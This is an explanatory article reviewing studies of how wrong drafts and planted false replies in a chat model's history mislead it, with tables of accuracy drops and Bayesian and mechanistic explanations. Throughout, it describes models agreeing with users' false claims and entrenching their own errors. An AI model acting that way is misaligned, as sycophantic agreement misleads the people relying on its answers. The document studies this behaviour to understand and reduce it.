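| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 63.1% | 76.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 43.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 30.0% | 48.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% | 17.5% |

On the ten AIME problems that passed the filter, a single wrong draft reduced the number of correct answers from GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, from 83 out of 160 (51.9%) to 28 (17.5%). With only ten problems, the exact figures depend heavily on which ones passed. Accuracy also fell on the larger sets. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 78% to 42% on 653 number puzzles, and one wrong draft lowered the accuracy of each of the eight open models by between 23 and 36 points on 569 general-knowledge questions. There were a few exceptions on the hardest competition, where some of the weaker models did slightly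 better with a wrong draft than without one.

The filter makes these drops larger than a typical user would see. The 569 general-knowledge questions came from a set of 2,629, and Cheng and colleagues removed most of the rest because the anchors nearly always agreed on them. A model is probably harder to mislead about a question it finds easy.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost few points, though sometimes more than on AIME 2024. With one wrong draft, GPT-5 lost about 6 points on each of the 2025 competitions. Cheng and colleagues tested these models only on the competitions because of the cost. The models' small losses may be partly because all the drafts came from weaker models. A strong model might be less likely to reject a mistake that it tends to make itself.

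Adding a draft also makes the input longer, and the study had no neutral text of the same length for comparison. Some of the drop may come from the added length, because *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that extra context on its own makes models reason more briefly and check their work less often. The next test gives good reason to think the draft's content also mattered.

### Tracing the draft's influence in a number puzzle

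In the Game of 24, the player gets four numbers and has to make 24 from them using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. With 4, 7, 8 and 8, one solution is

(7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4 = 24.

Such a formula can be drawn as a tree, with the last operation at the top and the four numbers at the tips of the branches. Tree edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into another, where each change adds, deletes or relabels one point. A wrong draft might be (7 − 8 ÷ 4) × 8, which equals 40. Swapping the 4 and the final 8 gives the correct solution and takes two relabellings, so the distance is 2. A solution that began by multiplying 7 by 4 would be further away.

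Cheng and colleagues measured how far each model's solutions were from the wrong draft and found that they were clearly closer when the model had read it. A longer input might make a model less accurate, but it wouldn't steer the model towards one particular wrong formula. The prompt had included a sentence allowing the model to reuse sound ideas from the draft, but the gap remained when they repeated the test without that sentence.

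Accuracy on the puzzle fell as well. Qwen3-32B, for example, went from 78% with no draft to 43% with one and 25% with two. Resemblance to a draft isn't always harmful, though, since the right solution may be one small change away from it.

### When the model knows that the draft is wrong

The simplest explanation would be that the models did not detect the mistakes. If so, stating in the prompt that the draft is wrong should solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the prompt to include several statements, in capitals, that the draft was incorrect, and a warning against copying its answer.

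The last column of the table shows mixed results. The label recovered more than half of Nemotron-32B's loss and about a third of Qwen3-32B's. It made no difference to GPT-OSS-20B, and GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the label than without it. On the general-knowledge questions, most models did better with a labelled draft than with no draft. That may be partly because these were multiple-choice questions, where ruling out one option makes the question easier.

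They also looked at just the cases where the model had declared the draft incorrect. In those cases, GPT-OSS-20B scored 28.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 51.9% with no draft, while Nemotron-32B scored 93.3%, compared with 83.8%. This comparison is biased in the models' favour, because an attempt in which the model spots the mistake is probably a good attempt in other ways too. Even with that advantage, GPT-OSS-20B did much worse for having read a draft it recognised as wrong.

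This suggests that correcting an agreement error may not stop it from leading to later errors. If the user in the mountain hut wrote "you were wrong about the boiling point", some models might still give a thermometer reading that was too high. The study did not test such a conversation, and models differ too much for us to predict what any one of them would do.

One of the experiments did use a model's own mistakes. GPT-OSS-20B attempted a problem, then repeatedly tried again, each time with its previous solution as a draft. Its accuracy gradually declined. When it instead made separate attempts and took the most common answer, its accuracy rose with the number of attempts.

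### Repeating the same mistake up to ten times

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers where a chat model's own replies normally go. The user asks a question, the assistant's turn contains a wrong answer, and the user asks the same question again. This repeats up to a set number of times before the model writes its own answer. The user never says that the earlier answers were wrong.

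The experiment used three small open models and six sets of multiple-choice questions about science, general knowledge, social situations and people's motives. The planted mistake was a wrong option chosen at random. The table gives the average accuracy over the six sets.

| Planted mistakes | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 58.0% | 41.2% |
| One | 58.8% | 48.1% | 24.2% |
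| Two | 55.4% | 44.5% | 21.8% |
| Three | 52.3% | 41.4% | 18.8% |
| Five | 49.3% | 37.8% | 15.7% |

The first planted mistake lowered accuracy by 6 to 17 points, and the next four together lowered it by another 8 to 10. Accuracy kept falling with each repetition, though each later mistake usually did less damage than the first. These figures are averages, and the drop varied widely between tasks. After five planted mistakes, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 97.0% to 95.2% on school science questions and from 40.9% to 15.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

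This only partly meets the definition of compounding. Each extra mistake came with another copy of the question, so the text also grew longer. The same mistake was repeated each time, whereas compounding in a conversation would usually involve several different ones.

Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models' wrong answers matched the planted option more often than chance would predict. GPQA Diamond questions have four options, three of them wrong. Nam and colleagues picked the planted option at random from those three, so about a third of a model's wrong answers should match it by chance. Across seven open models, the actual share was 45–87% after two planted mistakes and 75–99% after ten. After ten, nearly all of Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers matched the planted option.

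They also asked each of 50 questions 50 times and measured how much the answers varied, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers that went to option i. Entropy is 2 bits when all four options are equally common and 0 when the model always gives the same one. For Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 1.16 with no planted answers to 1.00, 0.68 and 0.48 after two, five and ten. For Qwen3-4B it fell from 0.78 to 0.15 after only two and to 0.02 after ten. A model that gives one answer 99% of the time and one other answer the rest of the time has an entropy of about 0.08, so Qwen3-4B had almost stopped varying its answers.

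Entropy may have fallen simply because the models were repeating the planted answers, though Nam and colleagues describe the fall as growing confidence. Entropy fell by similar amounts when the planted answers were correct, so copying an earlier answer is a general tendency that helps or harms depending on whether that answer is right.

Larger commercial models took a separate test of 43 geometry problems with numerical answers. The planted answer appeared twice and was usually the model's own most common mistake. Accuracy fell from 46% to 17% for GPT-4.1, from 65% to 38% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nam and colleagues report an average drop of 37%, measured relative to each model's starting accuracy, not in percentage points.

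A similar experiment with programming problems found an average relative drop of 36% after five wrong solutions. Each model was tested only on problems it had failed on its first attempt, so the result is weak evidence of how often a planted mistake makes a model fail a problem it would normally solve. In a test on opinions, models often switched to a stance that had been planted as their own.

### Why thinking helped in one study and not in the others

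Qwen3 models with thinking turned on were unaffected by wrong totals but lost a lot of accuracy after reading wrong drafts. Both studies included the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions, so a difference between models can't explain the different results, but the tasks were very different.

| | Sinha and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Nam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was wrong | Totals from earlier turns | A full solution to the current problem | An answer to the current question |
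| Where it came from | The researchers' software | Chosen anchor models | The tested model's common mistakes, or a random wrong option |
| Where it appeared | In the model's own turns | In the user's message | In the model's own turns |
| Could the model reuse it as its answer? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result for a thinking model | Qwen3 models stayed level | Qwen3-32B lost 24 points on AIME 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 27 points on geometry |

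To update a running total, a model needs only the latest total, the new word and the dictionary. It can ignore the other 98 totals, and the Qwen3 models' reasoning suggests that they did. A wrong draft is much harder to ignore because it addresses the same problem, it contains plausible steps, and the prompt includes an instruction to go through them. Thinking apparently protects a model much less from mistakes it has to think about than from mistakes it doesn't need to read.

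This favours the second of Sinha and colleagues' explanations, or at least the part about the models not referring back to their earlier answers. If reinforcement learning had taught the Qwen3 models to pursue the right answer whatever the text contained, the drafts should not have swayed them either.

Cheng and colleagues still found large losses when they removed the instruction to check the draft, so that instruction didn't cause the drop. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-32B scored 58% with no draft, 34% with a draft and the instruction to check it, and 23% with a draft but no instruction. Checking seems to have helped this model on that task, but it still scored 24 points lower than it did without a draft.

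Another important difference is whose mistakes the model read. Cheng and colleagues put nearly all the drafts in the user's message, and a draft came from the tested model only when that model was one of the three anchors. GPT-OSS-20B was never an anchor, so other models wrote every draft behind its fall to 17.5%. The main experiment therefore shows that wrong text misleads thinking models, but it doesn't show that their own wrong replies do.

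The result for Gemini 2.5 Pro fills part of this gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a thinking model, the wrong answers were in its own turns, and most of them were mistakes it tended to make anyway. It still lost 27 points, but Nam and colleagues limited its reasoning to 2,048 tokens, which may have been too few for it to start again.

Results from unedited text are less useful here because a hard problem can by itself cause errors in both the earlier and later parts of an answer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that both reasoning models and ordinary chat models were less likely to get the next part of a long answer right when more of the earlier parts were wrong. The pattern was weaker for code and stronger for one type of matrix calculation.

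An agreement error can resemble either kind of task. When the mountain cook asks for the thermometer reading, the model's earlier replies directly imply a wrong answer, much as a wrong draft does. If the cook instead makes a false claim about vitamins, the earlier replies contain nothing to copy, which is closer to the running total. A thinking model might therefore repeat its mistake about boiling water and still judge the vitamin claim correctly. Of these three studies, only Sinha and colleagues' shows that old mistakes can cause different ones, and only in models that weren't thinking.

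### Newer models

The newest models in these experiments, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, lost only a few points, but neither took the running-total test. A limited search found no replication of any of the three experiments on the leading models of late 2026. Even the studies by Serval and Şenol, from October and November 2026, used much older models.

*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) has the nearest recent result. It tested models on scientific problems spread over several turns. When the researchers altered the variables and symbols in the problems, GPT-5.6, a strong recent model, fell from 89.4% to 80.1% on one measure of accuracy. But they changed the problems, not the model's past answers, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 would be misled by its own mistakes.

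## Why a past reply could act as evidence

Wrong answers in a model's input can produce more wrong answers, but the edited histories don't show why. A chat model might infer from its earlier replies what sort of assistant is speaking, or it might take those replies as evidence about the world. It might also just copy their wording, or keep to a position because people usually do. These explanations differ on how far the errors spread. If a model infers that it is playing an agreeable assistant because it agreed with a false claim about boiling water, it also becomes more likely to accept a false claim about vitamins. If it only rates the boiling claim as more probable than before, its answer about vitamins should not change.

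### Inferring who is speaking

Pre-training text comes from a huge number of writers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, a 2026 paper, points out that a speaker's values change little between documents, so a model can predict the speaker's text better by inferring them.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave this kind of inference a mathematical form. They wanted to explain in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although its developers never trained it specifically to learn from examples. In their account, every training document has a hidden concept behind it, such as the usual layout of a short biography, and the model averages over the concepts that might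 lie behind the text so far:

p(next words | text) = Σ p(next words | concept, text) × p(concept | text).

As the examples accumulate, Bayes' rule gives more weight to the concept that fits them. Xie and colleagues proved that this leads to the best possible predictions if the model has learnt its training distribution exactly, the documents come from a fairly simple random process, and the concepts are different enough to tell apart. Real models and web text meet these conditions only roughly.

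In a chat, the hidden concept could be the assistant's character. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the assistant is accommodating and agrees with a false claim 80% of the time, and a 90% chance that it is strict and agrees 20% of the time. The chance that it agrees with the first false claim is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%.

An accommodating assistant is four times as likely to agree as one that is not, so each agreement multiplies the odds that the assistant is accommodating by four. Starting at 1:9, the odds rise to 4:9 after one agreement, 16:9 after two and 64:9 after three.

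| Agreements so far | Chance that the assistant is accommodating | Chance that it agrees next time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 26% |
| One | 31% | 38% |
| Two | 64% | 58% |
| Three | 88% | 73% |

This effect compounds, up to a ceiling of 80%. It also works in reverse. A strict assistant is four times as likely to correct the user, so one correction cancels one agreement.

The average error rate doesn't rise. If the model draws every reply from these probabilities, it agrees in 26% of conversations at both the first turn and the tenth. But the conversations diverge, with a tenth settling at an 80% rate of agreement and the rest at 20%. A benchmark that reports only the average for each turn would show a flat line, even though each reply influences the next.

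Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the Bayesian account by filling a chat history with up to 128 planted exchanges. In each exchange, the user asked whether the assistant would make a certain statement, and the assistant answered as a particular character would, such as a narcissist. The chance that Llama-3.1-8B gave the narcissist's answer to the next question rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off, as Bayes' rule predicts. Their fitted formula correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98 on held-out data. The character's answer was Yes for half the statements and No for the other half, so the model could not have succeeded by repeating one word.

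But the evidence added up more slowly than in the table. In their formula, the log odds grow with N^(1−α) instead of N, where N is the number of exchanges and α is fitted to the data. If α were 0.5, four agreements would count as only two, and the chance that the assistant is accommodating would be 64% instead of 97%.

A model can also infer a chatbot's name from replies planted in its conversation history. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that replies in German. When its history contained planted German replies, the model was more likely to present itself as Pangolin.

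These experiments used distinctive characters and many consistent examples, and neither measured agreement with a user's false claim. But a conversation can move a model away from its usual character even without planted replies. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from those typical of its assistant role while it talked to a simulated user in distress. If a model infers what kind of speaker it is from the conversation so far, that would also explain why wrong running totals led to new errors in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, since the history looked like the work of someone careless.

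### Counting one witness twice

A model might instead draw the wrong conclusion about the claim itself. Suppose it starts by giving the mountain cook's claim a 30% chance of being true, or odds of 3:7. The cook's assertion doubles the odds to 6:7, or 46%. The model then agrees only because the cook said so.

That agreement contains no new information, so the figure should still be 46% at the next turn. But if the model counts its own "yes" as a second witness, as reliable as the cook, the odds double again to 12:7, or 63%. The estimate now favors the claim being true, although the only evidence is one person's word. If the model repeats the claim and counts that too, the figure rises to 77%.

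The correct factor for the model's agreement is

P(model agrees | claim true, cook's word) / P(model agrees | claim false, cook's word).

This equals 1 when the model had nothing to go on except the cook's word, because it would have agreed either way.

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues illustrate the mistake with a question about who wrote a research paper. The model doesn't know and guesses "Maxwell". Its input now includes the claim that Maxwell is the author, which it may then treat as fact. The example is hypothetical, and they didn't test it on a chat model.

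### Mistaking an action for an observation

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain why a model trained on other people's text would make this mistake. In their simplest example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from records that include which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew.

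The expert finds the prize in every record, so the model correctly learns that if the expert has opened box 1, the prize is there. When the model has to choose a box itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. That choice goes into its input, where it looks just like one of the expert's choices, and the model predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is 50%.

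Let θ be the box that holds the prize and a the box opened. If the model treats its choice as an observation, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The 1 and the 0 are the chances that the expert would open box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and in box 2. They describe the expert, who knew θ, and not the model, which didn't. Ortega and colleagues argue that the model should treat its own choice as an intervention, written do(a), which means an action that did not depend on θ. The expert's probabilities then drop out of the formula:

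P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = ½.

What happens after the action is still evidence. If the model opens box 1 and finds a frog, it learns where the prize is.

A second example shows that the mistake can persist despite contrary evidence. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time, and the others pay out 25% of the time. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that treats its own choices as observations multiplies the odds that a machine is the best by six just because it picked that machine, while a failed pull only divides them by three. The odds therefore double even when the machine pays nothing. Ortega and colleagues show three simulated runs of 20 pulls with this mistake, and in two of them the model mostly played a bad machine. In three runs where the model treated its choices as interventions, it ended up on the best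 machine every time.

For language, the hidden θ is whatever the writers knew but didn't write down. Someone on a forum who confirmed that water boils hotter in the mountains may have had some reason to think so, and in general people's agreement is some evidence that a claim is true. A chat model that agrees to please the user had no such reason. If x₁ is the user's first message, x₂ the model's reply and x₃ the user's next message, Ortega and colleagues' formula for the hidden facts is

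P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(θ).

An ordinary sequence model also multiplies by P(x₂ | θ, x₁), as if a well-informed person had written the reply x₂. When θ represents whether the user's claim is true, this extra factor causes the double counting.

The same calculation produces the accommodating assistant when θ is the speaker's character, but in that case the result is harder to call an error. If the model treated its replies as interventions, it would agree 26% of the time at every turn. Treating them as observations gives the same average and only makes the assistant keep one character throughout a conversation, which a developer may well want. When θ is a fact about the world, however, treating replies as observations makes the model overconfident.

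The argument holds only if the writers of the training text relied on something the model can't see, and the rest of the input leaves that hidden fact uncertain. If the cook had pasted in a table of boiling points, the extra factor would hardly matter. Unlike exposure bias, the mistake would persist even in a model that had learnt its training text perfectly, so a larger model or more text of the same kind would not fix it.

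### What training on its own replies can change

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to let the model act during training and keep its actions in the history. The model is scored on how well it predicts what an expert who knows θ would do next, and it gradually learns not to treat its own earlier actions as evidence about θ. The procedure resembles DAgger, and recordings of the expert aren't enough, because the expert has to supply the right next step once the model departs from a recording.

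Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on a small transformer that played a padlock game. The padlock has 15 switches. Ten have the same correct setting in every game, while the other five vary, and only the experts in the training data know them. After training on the experts' games, the model guessed the last five settings but then predicted that the padlock would open. The researchers retrained it on its own games, with the failures marked as failures. The gap between its predictions and the real outcomes, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its accuracy hardly changed, going from 16.3% to 17.1%, so it was still guessing, but it no longer predicted success as if an expert had chosen the settings.

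They suggest that RLHF may help chat models in a similar way, since it also trains them on their own output. Whether it does depends on what the training rewards. In the padlock game, the model always found out whether it had failed. If a human rater doesn't know that water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, a reply that builds on the earlier agreement can score as well as a correct one.

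To discount its own words, a model must also be able to distinguish them from other text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found signs that chat models can do this. Five models read one another's answers to the same 20 prompts, and each model's next-token predictions had the lowest entropy on its own answers. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such difference. In OLMo-3, an open model with published checkpoints, the effect first appeared after fine-tuning on example responses, and only for text in the assistant's turn. Preference training then extended it to text outside that turn.

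This doesn't show that the models discount what they wrote. They became more certain when continuing their own text, which could just as easily make an earlier mistake harder to correct. G. and Lindsey didn't test factual claims, and the models they tested are well behind today's best. Their results do support the worry that models react differently to planted answers, because Llama-3.1-70B could often report that someone else had written the beginning of its answer.

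### Copying

A model could also repeat an agreement without inferring anything about the speaker or the world. Transformers contain attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, a type that continues repeated sequences. If "The cat sat on the mat" appears earlier and the model reaches "The cat" again, these heads make "sat on the mat" more probable. In a chat where several replies began with "You're right", they would make "right" more probable once a new reply began with "You're".

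Repetition also makes further repetition more likely. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, trained a model with 750 million weights on Wikipedia articles, then gave it the same sentence up to 100 times in a row. A single earlier copy made over 90% of the sentence's tokens more probable, and further copies raised the probabilities until they levelled off. The effect was strongest for sentences the model already rated as probable, which includes most of what it writes itself. The effect was weaker in their tests for sentences made of random tokens, but *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that even random sentences became nearly certain after enough copies.

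It isn't obvious where a model would learn this, because only about 0.02% of sentences in those Wikipedia articles immediately repeat the one before. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) traces it to repeated words and phrases in the training data, and reports that a training method aimed at such repetition stopped the endless loops.

Experiments that switch off induction heads provide evidence that these heads cause copying. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), removing more than three of them left a model practically unable to detect patterns in its input. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that removing them did more damage later in a text, so they may matter more in long conversations. For learning a task from a few examples, though, function-vector heads, which carry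 a summary of the task, mattered more. A model might therefore pick up the pattern "the user makes a claim and the assistant says yes" without copying particular words, which is close to inferring that the assistant is accommodating.

AI agents seem to imitate their own replies in this way. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that when an agent wrote the tenth token of a reply, for example, it paid unusually high attention to tokens around the tenth position in its earlier replies. As the history grew, attention to earlier replies increased while attention to the user's messages stayed about the same. These are correlations, and attention patterns don't always show what affects the output. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), removing the head whose attention shifted most during sycophantic replies had almost no effect on the output.

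### Keeping to a position

The human habit of defending an answer could explain snowballing both within a single reply and from one turn to the next. If speakers in the training dialogues rarely reverse themselves, a model that has said water boils at a higher temperature at high altitude would keep defending the claim, even if it gives the correct boiling point when asked in a new chat. Psychologists have found a similar bias in people, who tend to remember their own choices as better than they were.

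This differs from inferring an accommodating character, because the model keeps to what it said about one topic and doesn't become more agreeable in general. A model that had corrected the cook at first would keep to the correction and be harder to persuade otherwise. The strength of the effect depends on how often speakers in the training data take back a claim, which the studies above don't measure. Fine-tuning could also weaken the effect, since developers can include examples in which the assistant admits a mistake.

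### When an earlier reply should count

Some earlier replies should count as evidence. Suppose the model had looked up the boiling point with a tool before it answered the cook, and that such checks confirm 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones. A confirmation would raise the claim's chance of being true from 46% to 94%. The reply would then depend on the facts, so the argument for ignoring it would no longer apply. A reply may also be the only trace of a long and careful calculation, if the software removes the model's reasoning from later history.

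An earlier reply can also settle a matter by itself. If the model has named a variable "total" in a program or agreed to call the user by a nickname, it should keep using that name.

A checked "yes" and an unchecked one can look identical in the conversation history. A model that relies on both will build on its mistakes, but ignoring both would discard good work. It would help if replies included their basis, for example "I'm going by what you told me" or "I looked this up".

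### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations predict different results when a researcher changes one thing about the mountain hut conversation. The table lists what each predicts if it alone applies, though several could apply to a real model at once.

| Change to the conversation | Inferring the speaker | Double counting | Copying | Keeping to a position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next false claim is about vitamins | More agreement | No effect | More agreement, if the reply can start the same way | No effect |
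| A third person says the same words instead of the assistant | Effect mostly disappears | Effect remains | Effect remains | Effect mostly disappears |
| The assistant's agreement is worded differently | Effect remains | Effect remains | Effect weakens | Effect remains |
| The assistant adds that it only has the cook's word for it | Effect remains | Effect disappears | Effect remains | Effect mostly remains |

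The table omits Ortega and colleagues' causal error because it explains how a model comes to double count. A researcher would test this explanation by comparing models instead of conversations. The effect should shrink in a model trained on its own replies with corrections from an informed expert, but not in one trained only on more human text.

Existing results rule out a few simple explanations. When Sinha and colleagues had models keep running totals, old errors led to different new ones, so the models weren't just copying a wrong answer. The models Nam and colleagues tested did repeat the planted option, which fits every explanation except that the model infers the assistant is generally careless.

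It is also unclear whether old replies count as much as recent ones. A model that infers the speaker's character should use all of them. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) reports that a Markov process based on only the previous one or two turns could predict how often Google's Gemini agreed at each turn of a discussion. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that the attention heads most closely linked to sycophancy in Gemma-3 attended mainly to the latest part of the dialogue. Both findings suggest that recent turns matter most, but neither separates the effect of the model's replies from that of the user's messages.

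### Evidence from inside the models

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones using Gemma 3's internal activations, and then replayed scripted conversations to the model. In one script, the assistant talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. As the script went on, the classifications reversed for questions about that topic, so that the classifier labelled false answers as true. Its classifications for basic science questions stayed roughly the same.

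A script written by another model had much the same effect as a conversation Gemma had taken part in, so the change did not require Gemma's own words. A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was taking on a role suggested by the conversation. If so, the role was narrow, because a general shift towards saying false things should have affected the science questions too. Double counting and keeping to a position would also explain a change limited to one topic. The scripts also included the user's side, so the assistant's lines may not have caused the change.

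The closest work on agreement concerns the user's opinion. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, chose questions that a model answered correctly until the user suggested a wrong answer. They swapped activations between runs with and without the suggestion and found that in Llama-3.1-8B the opinion reached the end of the input around layer 12, while the model started retrieving its answer at layer 17. A small set of early attention heads carried the opinion, and switching them off removed most of the sycophancy but barely affected accuracy on ordinary questions.

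Those heads also responded when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, and they did not behave like typical induction heads. Simple copying therefore can't explain this kind of sycophancy. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a largely different set of heads was involved, and several of them appeared to suppress the model's original answer.

Chen and colleagues used models with 7 to 9 billion weights and a single stated opinion, and did not test a model's own earlier agreement. A researcher could use the same method to test this by planting "Yes, it boils hotter up there" in the assistant's turn and seeing which heads carry it to the next answer. If they are the heads that carry the user's opinion, the model is probably treating its own agreement as another person's statement, and if they are induction heads, it is probably copying.

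## Whether an answer weighs more because it is the model's own

If a chat model's history contains the line "Yes, water boils at a higher temperature up there", the claim could influence the next answer no matter who made it, and it could carry extra weight because it appears to be the model's own. Researchers have separated the two effects by keeping an answer the same and changing either whether the model can see it or whom it is attributed to in the prompt. In most of their experiments, models gave an answer more weight when it seemed to be their own, although the difference was small in several recent models. The tests mainly cover facts, moral dilemmas and political opinions, and only some include a user's view that the model could agree with.

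### Showing or hiding the first answer

Researchers can delete a language model's answer from the conversation history, whereas psychologists can't make people forget an answer they have just given. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this kind of deletion to measure how seeing a first answer affects the second. They worked mostly with the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

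Each question offered two latitudes for a city, for example 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak, and Gemma answered about three in four correctly. Kumaran and colleagues recorded its choice and its confidence, which is the probability it gave to that choice, rescaled to match how often it was right. They then asked the question again in a second prompt that included the first exchange. One version of this prompt showed Gemma's first answer, and the other replaced it with "xx".

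The second prompt also described advice from another language model, which the researchers invented so they could control its answers. This adviser gave the same answer as Gemma, gave the opposite answer, or had its answer replaced by "xx". Its stated accuracy ranged from 50%, which is no better than chance, to 100%.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when it could not see the first one and in 13.1% when it could. Under opposing advice, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. When Gemma could see its first answer and the advice agreed with it or was missing, it never changed its answer in 24,000 trials.

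Some of the switching with a hidden answer is chance, because the software may pick a different token the second time. But seeing the first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it. With no advice, that confidence was almost exactly right on average when the answer was hidden and 0.21 too high, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the answer was visible, even though the prompt contained no new evidence about the city. Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias.

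The same bias appeared in three other models:

| Model | Fall in changes of mind when the first answer was visible, across all advice | Changed its answer under opposing advice, first answer hidden | Changed its answer under opposing advice, first answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 87.9% | 83.8% |
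| o1-preview | 24.5 points | 81.8% | 36.2% |

When nobody challenged it, GPT-4o changed 0.7% of its answers if they were visible and 35.2% if they were hidden. When it received opposing advice, seeing its answer made little difference. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early thinking model, still showed the bias, so thinking did not remove it, though Kumaran and colleagues could run only 150 questions per condition on that model. A small DeepSeek model changed its answer more often after advice that agreed with it than after advice that disagreed, so they did not analyse that model further. All of these models are now old.

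The pattern also held outside geography. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a formula to Gemma's answers on general-knowledge questions, using its initial confidence, the advice it received and whether its first answer was visible. The same formula closely matched what Gemma did on school mathematics problems.

### Copying or ownership

Gemma clearly used the question again when it reconsidered an answer, rather than just copying the letter it saw. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with a task it always got right, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these wrong answers, compared with 8.8% of its own right ones.

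This rules out blind copying but not a weaker tendency to copy. A model can overrule a wrong letter more easily when it can reliably tell which number is even than when it is half guessing about a latitude. Even on this task, which it could do perfectly, Gemma left about a quarter of the wrong answers in place, averaged over the different kinds of advice.

Another possibility is that models give more weight to anything in the prompt than to what they learnt in training. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues invented 400 cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the evidence was as visible as the first answer. Gemma still changed its answer less often when the first answer was visible (17.2% of cases) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

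The most telling experiment changed only the description of the answer, which the prompt now attributed to another language model of similar size and unknown accuracy. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The difference was not significant, so the bias had disappeared even though the prompt showed the same kind of letter as before. This result is expected if Gemma keeps to its own position, but not if it copies the visible answer or counts every statement as evidence.

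Gemma relied heavily on its own first answer and ignored another model's answer, which is close to the reverse of what the evidence justified. Its own answer added no new information, because it came from the same knowledge that Gemma would use the second time. The other model's answer would have been at least partly independent, although its unknown accuracy was some reason to discount it.

### How one model can be both stubborn and easily swayed

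Gemma stuck to a visible answer without good reason, but it also gave up hidden answers far too easily. Kumaran and colleagues measured this against an ideal reasoner who applies Bayes' rule. If the model's confidence in its first answer is c, and an adviser with accuracy a picks the other option, the ideal new confidence is

(1 − a)c / [(1 − a)c + a(1 − c)].

Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in an answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The formula gives 0.24/0.38, or 63%, so Gemma should lower its confidence but keep its answer.

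When Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the ideal amount. In the example, its confidence would drop by 43 points instead of 17, to 37%, and it would switch answers.

When Gemma could see its answer, it still gave opposing advice about twice as much weight as it should have, a drop of 34 points in this example. Seeing the answer adds back 21 points, so Gemma ends at 67% and keeps its answer. This is close to the ideal 63% only because two large errors nearly cancel out. The example applies average figures to a single case, so real cases will vary.

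Gemma was sensitive even to worthless advice. An adviser who is right half the time on two-option questions provides no information, so an ideal reasoner would ignore the advice. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma resisted such advice more often than not only if its initial confidence was at least about 77%. This threshold rose to 92% for advisers with 60% accuracy and 96% for those with 70% accuracy.

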